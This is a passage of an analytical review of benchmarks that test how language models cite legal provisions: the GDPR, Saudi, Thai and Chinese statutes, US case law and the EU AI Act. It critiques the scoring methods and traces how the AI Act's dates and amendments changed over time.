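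A study by Fan and colleagues may help explain both mistakes. They asked models to recite articles of Chinese statutes as they stood at different times between 2000 and 2025. All the models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, close to the end of their training data, and worse on earlier and later ones. If models tend to reproduce the version that appeared most often in training, they will give outdated answers about later periods and apply law that is too recent to earlier ones.

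## Citing articles of data-protection law: invented provisions and rejected true ones

A model may describe a rule correctly but fail to identify the article that contains it. This matters in a privacy policy because a lawyer or regulator may look the article up. Alrajeh (*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, 2026) tested three free models on the articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The models nearly always cited the right article of the GDPR and usually cited the wrong article of the Saudi law, whether the question was in Arabic or English.

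### Four kinds of question

Alrajeh wrote 60 questions about each law and checked the expected answers against the official texts. Each question has an Arabic and an English version, which makes 240 prompts per model. The examples below follow the benchmark's pattern.

| Kind of question | Number per law | Example | Correct answer | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24 | Which article of the GDPR covers the erasure of data? | Article 17 | Recall |
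| True premise | 9 | Does Article 17 of the GDPR govern erasure? | Yes | Willingness to confirm a correct pairing |
| False premise | 9 | Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern the reporting of breaches to the authority? | No, it governs data portability | Acceptance of a wrong pairing |
| No correct article | 18 | Which article of the GDPR fixes compensation at €500? | None | Abstention |

The models answered closed-book. The prompt always let them reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure, so they never had to guess. The scoring treats both replies as abstention, although the first is a definite answer, and a correct one if the article doesn't exist.

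The July 2026 test used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. None was a leading model at the time, but Alrajeh chose them because small firms and individuals in the region mostly rely on free models. Usage limits cut the planned 720 answers to 372. The questions ran in random order, so the missing answers shouldn't favour either law, but Gemini's results come from only 55 answers.

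### Right on the GDPR, wrong on the Saudi law

| Model | Answers | GDPR, all questions | GDPR, direct | Saudi law, all questions | Saudi law, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 89% | 100% | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 91% | 94% | 32% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 93% | 100% | 46% | 40% |

On the Saudi questions, a program that always answered "no" or "no such article" would score 27 out of 60, or 45%, because it would get all 9 false-premise questions and all 18 questions with no correct article right. Two of the models scored well below that, and Gemini roughly matched it.

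The language of the question made no consistent difference. Nemotron did better in English than in Arabic (63% correct against 58%), as did Gemini (76% against 65%), but GPT-OSS did better in Arabic (64% against 55%). Alrajeh concludes that accuracy depends on how much of a law's text and commentary the training data contain. That seems right, since the web has many pages about the GDPR, and models tend to get rarely mentioned facts wrong.

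The models seem to have learned roughly where the Saudi law covers each subject. On questions that had a correct article, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of it. The law has 43 articles, so a wrong article picked at random would be that close at most about 14% of the time. The models wrongly cited Article 13, on the information people must receive, 12 times, and Article 7, on consent, 10 times.

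Alrajeh counts every wrong article number as a fabrication, but only a number outside the range 1 to 43, such as "Article 57", would be an invented provision of this law. A wrong number within that range is an ordinary factual error. It is harder to notice because the article exists, and a reader has to open it to see that it covers something else. The models' own confidence ratings don't help readers spot wrong citations, since 91% of those citations were rated 0.8 or higher out of 1.

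### A 72-hour deadline that no article contains

Article 33 of the GDPR generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a data breach to the authority. Saudi Arabia also has a 72-hour deadline, but according to Alrajeh it is in the implementing regulations, to which the law leaves such details. If a compliance officer in Riyadh asks which article of the law sets the deadline, the correct answer is that none does. A helpful answer would add that the deadline is in the regulations.

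The question is difficult because almost everything in it is true. The deadline exists, the law does deal with breaches, and the officer is wrong only about which document sets the deadline. If the model names an article anyway, she will still report a breach on time, but her policy will cite the wrong source. If she watches only the law for amendments, she could miss a change to the deadline in the regulations.

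In *LexAgentHallu*, a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call confusing sources of different rank a "hierarchy error" and list it separately from inventing a source and from misapplying a real one. They also found that, on average, 68% of correct answers to objective questions had at least one legal error in the reasoning. That figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because the researchers kept only objective questions that six other models had failed every time, and a model judge identified the errors.

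In Alrajeh's test, the models cited an article of the Saudi law in six of nine answers about deadlines that exist only in the regulations. That rate is above their average on the Saudi questions with no correct article, but with only nine answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 93%. The strict scoring would also count a model as fabricating if it cited the article containing the duty to report breaches, even though that article would lead the officer to roughly the right place.

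Another of these questions was about Article 32, which a later amendment repealed. Two of four answers said what it covers. Alrajeh treats any description of it as a fabrication, but if a model had accurately recalled the old text, its answer would be outdated rather than invented.

Across all questions with no correct article, the models abstained 89% of the time on the GDPR and 50% on the Saudi law. They abstained less on the law they had learned less about, which is the opposite of what a user would want. This is probably because a model must have learned a law fairly well to recognise that nothing in it fits. If so, many of the correct replies on the GDPR reflect knowledge of the law more than caution.

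### Why true and false premises belong together

A test with only false premises can't distinguish a model with accurate knowledge of the law from one that rejects every premise, because rejecting everything earns a perfect score. If half the premises are true, a model that rejects everything scores 50%, and so does one that accepts everything.

The share of true premises a model confirms minus the share of false premises it accepts is 0 for both of these models and 100 points for a perfect one. Alrajeh's three models together confirmed 57.7% of the true premises and accepted 19.2% of the false ones, a difference of 38.5 points. They would have looked fairly reliable if tested only on false premises, but they failed to confirm 42.3% of the true ones.

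Some of those failures were presumably a plain "no", the same kind of mistake as ChatGPT's denial that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro. Others may have been "unsure", which is reasonable for a model that doesn't know the law, but Alrajeh's figures don't separate the two.

Combining the results for the two laws also hides a large difference. The models got about 20 of roughly 50 premise questions right on the Saudi law, and more than 40 of a similar number on the GDPR (counts estimated from the published rates). Tossing a coin would get about 25 right.

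Even on the GDPR, retrieval doesn't stop models from accepting false premises. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) gave six retrieval systems 26 false-premise questions written by a legal expert. One type of question they describe assumes that the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems accepted the premise and answered on that basis.

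The systems made errors in 11.5% to 53.9% of their answers to the 26 questions, and every system did worse on these than on the expert's other GDPR questions. Das and colleagues count any claim that the reference doesn't support as an error, so the rates also include answers that rejected the premise and then added something unsupported. They had no matching set of true premises, so their results can't show whether the best system recognised the false premises or just tended to disagree.

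### Invented laws in Thai answers

Alrajeh's questions name the law, so the article is the only part of the citation a model can get wrong. In *NitiBench+*, the Thai benchmark, models read the facts of a court case and must name both the law and the section. The researchers looked up each citation in a collection of Thai statutes and left out those they couldn't settle that way.

Answering from memory, 33 models produced 19,815 citations of provisions that don't exist. Of these, 16,209 cited laws that are not in the statute book, and 3,606 cited nonexistent sections of real laws. Most of the invented laws came from two small NVIDIA models, Nemotron 3 Nano and its Omni version, which invented 44.3% and 53.0% of the sections they cited. The totals therefore reflect these two models more than a typical one.

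The leading models almost never invented a provision, even when citing from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, and all of them existed. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. But GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a commercial model with extra training for legal work, invented 11.1% of the sections it cited.

With a tool that searched the law in force, the rate was at or near zero for all 13 proprietary models, including that one. But OpenThaiGPT 8B never called the tool and invented 23.8% of its citations, the same share as when it answered from memory.

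A citation of a real section can still be wrong or irrelevant. With the search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 found 88% of the sections the courts relied on, but those made up only 39% of the sections it cited. Many of the others may be harmless citations of related law, since the grading penalized extra citations only lightly. Still, checking that each cited provision exists would have caught all 19,815 invented citations in the Thai test but very few of the errors in the Saudi test, where the models mostly cited real articles that covered something else.

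### Real sections whose text has changed

As with the amended German statutes, a model can cite the right section and still give the wrong answer if the text has changed since the events. *NitiBench+* reports that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that Parliament or another authority has since amended or repealed. For Supreme Court decisions, the share is 67.1%. Of the 1,031 acts that Parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amend or repeal earlier ones.

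A woman died without a husband, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the relevant section of the law didn't list siblings among those entitled to it. An amendment later added them. A model using the current text will cite the right section number but wrongly answer that the sister qualifies.

To measure the effect of this, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models the sections that each court had relied on, in either the old or the current wording. A panel of model judges graded the answers from 0 to 10. The current wording lowered the average grade by 0.25 where the law had been amended and by 0.79 where it had been repealed. The drop was 0.45 for amendments that changed the rule and zero for those that changed only the phrasing.

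The researchers argue that checking citations misses this loss. A good reason to think so is that an amended section usually keeps its number. Their own reason is weaker. They note that the score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 when the rule had changed, but that score runs from 0 to 1 and the grade from 0 to 10, so the two falls are about equal in proportion.

### When the right authority is missing

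Sometimes none of the sources given to a model supports the point it has to make. Demir (2026) created this situation in *Commit or Abstain?* using CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions about American case law. Each question quotes a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five candidates states what the earlier case decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of 5,314 questions by replacing the right candidate with a similar one from another case.

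Six ordinary language models picked one of the five candidates in 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of the 1,670 questions where the right candidate was missing. When the right candidate was present, each model wrongly answered "none" less than 8% of the time.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong candidate in 30.1% of the questions that had no right one and answered "none" to 26.2% of the questions that did. An untrained version of Qwen3-8B picked a wrong candidate less often, in 21.8% of the questions without a right one, but only because it answered "none" most of the time, including on 58.1% of the questions that had a right candidate. As with false premises, both error rates are needed to judge a model.

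Accuracy doesn't show this trade-off because it counts both mistakes equally. Another decision model, pplx-decider, picked a wrong candidate in 56.5% of the questions that had no right candidate, nearly twice as often as Jev. Yet its overall accuracy was higher, at 73.1% compared with Jev's 63.9%, because most questions had a right candidate and pplx-decider seldom abstained on those.

A lawyer would usually prefer an unnecessary search to a false citation in a court filing. Demir therefore scores a system by *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of the questions and sent 3.0% to a person unnecessarily. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the figures were 9.4% and 12.7%. The two arrangements score the same when

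18.4*k* + 3.0 = 9.4*k* + 12.7, so *k* ≈ 1.1

The second opinion is therefore worth having if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review. It added only about 1% to the cost.

The test differs considerably from a question about a statute, because the models chose from a list instead of recalling an article, and the replacements were similar enough to be mistaken for correct answers. Demir also used mostly inexpensive models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so leading models might abstain more reliably. Even so, the pattern resembles the Saudi results, where the models cited an article in 48% of the answers for which no article was correct.

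### The 2024 rates and what has changed

Articles about legal AI still quote much higher error rates from 2024. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked models direct questions about randomly chosen American federal court cases, such as whether a case existed or what it had decided. ChatGPT 4 answered falsely 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. The models also often accepted users' false legal premises.

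Those figures come from models that are now obsolete and from an unusually hard task, since a randomly chosen case is often obscure. Error rates for case law are also a poor guide to those for statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the precedents that models cited were false, compared with only 14.8% of the laws.

Newer models invent far fewer cases, though progress has not been steady. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. OpenAI has released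 several models since GPT-5.1, so the rise may not have lasted.

Courts are seeing more false citations, partly because more people use AI to write filings. Lou and Shin note that such citations appeared in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. A public database that Demir cites listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

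## A 2026 test of AI assistants on the EU AI Act

An answer can cite a real article, describe it accurately and still be wrong because another provision contains an exception. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) compares five assistants built for regulatory work with three general-purpose systems on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. The best systems got every required point right on about nine in ten questions. Many of the most common errors were omissions, but some answers lost marks even though the Act supports them.

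### Entrants, questions and grading

The German regulatory affairs company regenold GmbH ran the contest and paid for all of it. It invited about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five entered. Three of the entrants were Pharos Labs, which makes AI for healthcare; Ansvar AI, which makes tools for law and security; and Antifragile AI, which works on compliance. The other two, a company and a university lab, chose to stay anonymous after seeing their results.

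The general-purpose systems were GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts from the Act for each question, and an unnamed model from early 2025 with built-in search. None of the three answered without search or retrieved excerpts, so the test can't show how much retrieval helped.

One researcher wrote the questions and another reviewed them. GPT-5.4-mini generated some draft questions from random passages of the Act, and the researchers corrected or discarded these. Each question comes with a model answer, up to five criteria and usually a list of provisions to cite. For example, an answer about how the Act defines "risk" must mention both the probability and the severity of harm, and cite Article 3(2).

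GPT-5.4 judged each answer three times, marking each criterion as passed or failed, while a program checked the references. A person who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with all of them. Because GPT-5.4 was instructed never to question the criteria, this agreement is evidence that it applied them properly, but not that they stated the law correctly.

Each system took the test in two modes. In "easy" mode, it received only the question. In "hard" mode, the question followed a prepared conversation about the Act. After the system answered, the user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked again, and only the reply to this objection counted.

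### Four systems almost level on correctness

The overall score is the geometric mean of eight metrics, including speed, tone and conciseness. The overall scores in this table were calculated from the published metrics. Both these scores and the last four columns are for easy mode.

| System | All criteria met, easy | All criteria met, hard | Expected references found | Answer conciseness | Reference conciseness | Overall |
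|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 92% |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% | 57.5% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 67.2% | 53.2% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% | 67.9% | 52.3% | 83% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 51.9% | 50.9% | 76% |
| Unnamed model with search | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 71% |
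| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% | 39.6% | 41.1% | 65% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 74.1% | 68.2% | 61% |

Virgolin and colleagues conclude that two specialised assistants outperformed the general-purpose systems and that specialisation alone doesn't guarantee a good result. The first conclusion holds for the overall score but not for the correctness of the answers. In easy mode, the top four systems each met all the criteria on 98 to 100 of the 110 questions, and in hard mode GPT-5.5 with excerpts did best.

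Pharos Labs leads mainly because its answers are shorter and cite fewer unnecessary provisions. In easy mode, Pharos Labs and GPT-5.5 with excerpts both average about 93.5% on the four metrics for correct answers and references, while Ansvar AI averages 95%. Short answers are useful, but these results give a buyer who cares mostly about accuracy little evidence for choosing a specialist over GPT-5.5 with a copy of the Act.

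Speed also has a large effect on the overall score, because each second of delay reduces the score for speed by a point. The university lab scored 15.9% for speed. If it had scored 90% with the same answers, its overall score would have been about 76% instead of 61%.

The user's objection had no consistent effect. GPT-5.5 with web search got worse, while the unnamed model improved, perhaps because the objection gave it a second attempt at questions it had first answered badly.

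Regenold's funding seems a smaller problem than the test's design. The company entered no system under its own name, and it has released the code so others can repeat the evaluation. It did choose the questions, criteria and metrics, and its advice that buyers should demand evidence from benchmarks suits a company that runs one. But that commercial interest wouldn't explain why GPT-5.5 did so well. A more serious weakness is that one person's reading of the Act determined most of the criteria. The judge model may also give GPT-5.5 higher scores because both come from OpenAI. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, so the five entrants may not be typical of regulatory assistants.

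### What the systems got wrong

Across all systems and both modes, about 18% of verdicts had at least one unmet criterion. Ten questions account for more than a third of these failures. Each of the ten questions had 48 verdicts (eight systems × two modes × three rounds of judging).

| Subject of the question | Failed verdicts | What the criterion required | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring or deduplicating data for a sensitive use | 45 | A clear "no" | Marked as vague, but defensible |
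| Detecting patterns in decisions for a sensitive use | 43 | A clear "no" | Marked as vague, but defensible |
| Using a high-risk system for a harmless new purpose | 39 | No logs needed if the use is not high-risk | Marked as wrong content, but defensible |
| A contractor that supplies gas | 39 | The duties of providers and deployers | Missing provision |
| Using sensitive data to correct bias | 36 | Compliance with data-protection law | Missing condition |
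| Systems already on the market | 36 | The rule for public authorities' systems and large IT systems in Annex X | Missing exception |
| The Act's risk categories | 33 | A note that "limited risk" is not a legal definition | Missing clarification |
| A deployer that notices a risk | 30 | The kind of risk that triggers the duty | Missing condition |
| Checking emails for payment confirmations | 30 | A clear statement that this is not high-risk | Vague reply |
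| A provider that learns of a risk | 28 | Both investigation and corrective action | Wrong content, according to the criterion |

Half of the ten errors are omissions. For example, one question was about when the developer of a high-risk system may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to detect bias. Pharos Labs' answer included strict access controls and confidentiality but left out compliance with data-protection law. The Act's safeguards apply in addition to that law, so a company that followed the answer exactly could still break the GDPR.

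On questions marked "hard", 31% of verdicts were failures, compared with 17% on "easy" ones. But systems failed about 13% of the individual criteria in both groups. The hard questions had twice as many criteria on average, so there was more to leave out.

None of the ten involves an invented provision or a rule wrongly described as in force. This is only weak evidence that such errors were rare, because an answer that met every criterion passed even if it also contained false claims. An invented article would have counted only as an unnecessary reference.

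The test also judged answers by the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, although the evaluations continued until about mid-August, after the July amendment had entered into force. The European Parliament and Council deleted Article 10(5), which the question on sensitive data names, and moved its content to a new Article 4a. An assistant with web search could have found the current law and lost marks because its answer differed from an outdated reference answer.

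### Accurate on one article, wrong without another

In the gas question, a private contractor runs a region's gas supply for the local government. The contractor licenses an AI system, adapts it and puts it into service under its own brand. It wants to know which parts of the Act to read and whether it must do a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how the system could affect people's rights.

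According to the law firm Freshfields, private companies that provide public services must do this assessment for most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. But the duty doesn't cover safety components of critical infrastructure, which includes gas supply, so the benchmark's expected answer is no. An assistant that found only the general rule would answer yes.

Pharos Labs lost marks on this question for a different omission. It mentioned the duties of *providers*, which develop a system or market it under their own name, but not those of *deployers*, which use one. The contractor is both. Deployers' duties include competent human oversight and keeping logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A contractor that followed the answer could therefore break the law as a deployer, even if it met all its duties as a provider.

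These omissions arise naturally from searching for text that resembles the question. The rule about public services resembles the contractor's question, but an exception may be in another article or an annex and share few words with the question. A reader would have to follow the cross-reference to find it.

*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, May 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem. Its 231 questions concern South Korean rules for publicly funded research, which have five levels, from statutes to a manual. The expected references for each question are all the provisions that govern the case. For example, a question about a sanction also requires the provisions on settling accounts and on disqualification.

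Their own system, RefWalk, works in three steps:

1. It retrieves articles that resemble the question.
2. It adds the articles one step away through a citation or a delegation, such as "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree", and ranks them all together.
3. It writes each claim under the rule that supports it, instead of adding citations at the end.

Ju and Lee report that RefWalk found more of the required provisions than earlier methods and cited them more accurately. On American health-privacy rules, which have fewer layers, existing systems had little room to improve. RefWalk follows references for only one step, so it could miss an exception two references away unless its first search had already found an article in between. Test writers also find it difficult to compile the complete set of required provisions. An automatic check had to correct the expected references in 38% of the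 Korean items.

An assistant can also go wrong by following a reference to a provision that has since changed. Another of regenold's questions concerns an industrial robot with an AI module that slows it down near workers. Under Article 43(3), makers of products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I check the AI requirements as part of the product's usual safety assessment. EU machinery law was in Section A until the July 2026 amendment moved it to Section B, and most of the Act doesn't apply to products under Section B. An assistant that quotes Article 43(3) correctly but relies on the old Annex I could therefore give the robot's maker the wrong procedure.

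### When "not necessarily" is correct

Article 3(2) defines "risk", so a request for the definition is a *lookup* question, and the answer doesn't depend on who asks. Whether a particular system is high-risk is a *classification* question, and the answer can depend on facts the user hasn't given. The checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* includes what the provider intends the system to do, whether the system falls under Annex I or Annex III, and whether an exemption applies.

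Systems most often failed the question of whether an AI system that structures or deduplicates information for a use in Annex III is high-risk. Pharos Labs' answer began "Not necessarily." The judge failed it because the criterion required a clear "no" and listed "not necessarily" as an example of a failing answer.

The Act supports Pharos Labs. Systems listed in Annex III are normally high-risk, but Article 6(3), in the version on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts those that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives examples of such tasks, including turning unstructured data into structured data and detecting duplicate applications. So the answer is usually no. But an Annex III system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data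 to evaluate them, is always high-risk. A tool that copies job applicants' qualifications into a table would probably be exempt, but not if it also estimated each applicant's reliability.

An unconditional "no" is even harder to defend for systems that detect patterns in decisions. The exemption covers them only if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. It isn't clear from the question whether anyone reviews the output. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Freshfields describes them, the degree of human involvement can also support an argument for the exemption.

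In Regenold's own prepared conversation for hard mode, the user asks whether every Annex III system is automatically high-risk, and the assistant answers no but adds that the exemption doesn't apply to profiling. A system that relied on that answer and replied "not necessarily" a few turns later would fail.

Virgolin and colleagues concede that these two results "may partly reflect the annotator's preference", because the annotator assumed that users want an unambiguous answer. Accepting the conditional answers would add at most 1.8 percentage points to any system's share of fully correct answers, and would hardly change the ranking because nearly every system failed both questions. The greater risk is that developers who use the list of common failures to improve their products will teach an assistant to leave out a legal condition.

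Under German examination law, examiners must not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers. Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic graders follow this rule.

Some conditional answers should be marked as failures. One user asked whether she had to keep logs when using a powerful language model to check emails for payment confirmations. GPT-5.5 with excerpts replied that this would not normally be high-risk unless it fell within a high-risk category. But she had described the use and needed to know whether it fell within such a category. The model could have compared her description with Annex III and told her that the use didn't fall within any category there. Using a powerful model doesn't make this use high-risk either.

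A grader that looks only for a clear "no" will treat this evasive reply and Pharos Labs' "not necessarily" as the same mistake. To tell them apart, the grader must check the condition against the Act, as with any conditional answer, and check whether the question leaves the relevant fact unstated.

The question about a new purpose shows how looking up a rule can depend on classifying the system first. A company wants to use a high-risk system outside its intended purpose, in a way its lawyers consider harmless, and asks whether it must keep logs. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is easy to look up, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Under the criterion, the company doesn't need to keep logs if the new use isn't high-risk. Pharos Labs answered that the company must still keep them for at least six months. That answer is at least defensible, because classification depends on the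 purpose the provider intended, so the system arguably stays high-risk whatever this company does with it.

### Other tests on the AI Act

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrieval system on 339 invented AI systems. It had to classify each one as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk in a single word, so it could not give a conditional answer. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high-risk, 0.65 for limited-risk and 0.45 for minimal-risk. It recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk systems and seems to have labelled most of the rest as limited-risk.

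That result may reflect the categories as much as the model. The European Commission uses all four labels to explain the Act, but the Act doesn't clearly define limited or minimal risk. Davvetas and colleagues based limited risk partly on Article 10, whose data requirements apply to high-risk systems. Under Regenold's benchmark, an answer fails if it lists "limited risk" without explaining that the term has no legal definition. A model could therefore lose marks in one test for using a label that the other requires.

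Ratings allow more room for intermediate cases. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how well fictional AI systems complied with the Act, based on 120 excerpts of technical documentation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.856 with those of legal experts, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Tsalera, Pagiatakis and Papadakis, whom Virgolin and colleagues cite, compared models with and without retrieval on 100 multiple-choice questions about the Act. Multiple-choice questions can offer a conditional answer, but they can't show whether a model would have mentioned the condition unprompted.

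Finck (2026) argues in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law* that no existing benchmark can evaluate doctrinal reasoning, the interpretive core of legal work. Regenold published its results later, but its questions about Annex III have the same gap, because they require interpretation and the criteria accept only one word. A better criterion for the deduplication question would be "no, unless the system profiles people", and it would accept "not necessarily" from any assistant that explained why.

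## Invented sequences of events in the history of a rule

An AI assistant can describe the AI Act's current duties correctly and still give a false account of how they came about. It might describe a vote that never took place, or say a duty was brought forward when it was postponed. Such errors can mislead people about which rule applied to them on an earlier date, as in the chemical-spill example. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. In the closest test, on Bangladeshi customs rules, models often put changes in the wrong order or attached the right date to the wrong change, but the test didn't count invented events.

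### The path that EU laws follow

Legislative histories are easy to imitate because they are so alike. The AI Act and the 2026 law that amended it went through the same nine steps in the same order.

| Step | AI Act | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Council's negotiating position | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament's negotiating position | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
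| Provisional agreement between the two | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's vote | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's approval | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 |
| Publication | 12 July 2024 | 24 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |

The dates for the AI Act come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD* and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. Those for the amendment come from the Council's page, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the regulation that the European Parliament and Council signed.

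A model that has learned the usual sequence of events from the histories of many laws can write a believable history of a law it knows little about. If it can't recall the date of an event, it may produce a plausible one instead. Invented article numbers, and the invented explanations that accompany some denials, probably arise in the same way.

A particular law can also depart from the usual pattern. The AI Act entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, as EU laws normally do, but its amendment did so on the third. A model that assumed twenty days would say the amendment entered into force on 13 August 2026 instead of 27 July. The original Act applied its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August, so the mistake would imply that those rules were binding for 11 days before the postponement took effect.

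Vote counts are just as easy to confuse. Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. It approved the amendment by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The AI Act's timetable continues after its entry into force. The current dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending regulation. The original dates are from *Article 113*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision as first adopted.

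| Applies from | Rules | Date in the original Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) |
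| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

A model that gives a wrong date may be repeating an official page rather than inventing it, because official pages don't always agree on these dates. EUR-Lex dates the Commission's proposal to 22 April 2021, a day later than the Council does. Parliament's page gives the year of the final vote as 2023 in one paragraph and 2024, which is correct, in another. The Council says each country must have a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI systems under supervision, by 2 December 2027, while the Commission says 2 August 2027. The Council last reviewed its page on 29 June 2026, before the amendment was published, but only the text of the law can settle which deadline is right.

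### A faulty history, event by event

The answer in this table is constructed, not produced by a model. The question is how the AI Act's high-risk rules got their current dates.

| Constructed statement | Official record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021." | The Commission did so on 21 or 22 April. | Correct |
| "Parliament rejected the text in October 2023 and sent it back to its committees." | Parliament held no such vote. Its negotiators were meeting the Council's that month. | Invented event |
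| "In 2024 the Council approved the Act, and Parliament then voted for it." | Parliament voted on 13 March and the Council approved the Act on 21 May. | Wrong order |
| "The Act entered into force on 12 July 2024." | That was the day of publication. The Act entered into force on 1 August. | Wrong date |
| "In November 2025 the EU adopted a law that changed the dates for high-risk systems." | The Commission proposed the law that month. The EU adopted it in summer 2026. | Bill reported as law |
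| "The law brought the rules for stand-alone systems forward from December 2027 to August 2026." | The law postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027. | Reversed change |

An *invented event* never happened, while the other four errors distort something that did. This makes invented events harder to check. A reader who looks up the Act's entry into force will find the right date straight away, but one who looks for the October vote will find nothing and may assume she searched in the wrong place.

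A *wrong date* can come from a forecast that proved incorrect. In its *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), published that March, the Future of Privacy Forum predicted that the Act would be published in May and that the first prohibitions would apply in December 2024. The Official Journal published the Act in July, and the prohibitions applied from February 2025. A model that learned the forecast could report the predicted dates as the actual ones. An answer that gave 2 August 2027 as the date for the whole Act, based on an earlier version of the European Commission's timeline, would be stale instead, because that date was right until the amendment.

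A wrong date often produces a *wrong order*. One paragraph on Parliament's own page dates its final vote to March 2023, three months before Parliament agreed its negotiating position. A careful reader could spot that error without knowing the correct year.

An answer with a *bill reported as law* may get every event right and misstate only the bill's legal effect. The word "adopted" makes this mistake easy. The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline uses it for three separate votes in February and March 2024, although the Council didn't approve the Act until May. Someone who read that a committee had "adopted" the text could reasonably think it was already law.

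In a *reversed change*, the model gets the direction wrong, for example by writing "raised" for "lowered" or "postponed" for "brought forward". Sometimes the direction depends on which earlier text is used for comparison. The amendment gives providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to mark AI-generated content. The Council describes the grace period as reduced from six months to three, apparently compared with the Commission's proposal. But the original Act had no such grace period, so the amendment gave those providers about four more months. A model that copied the word "reduced" would lead them to think they had less time than before.

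### Why a history is harder to get right than a date

Suppose a history has six steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

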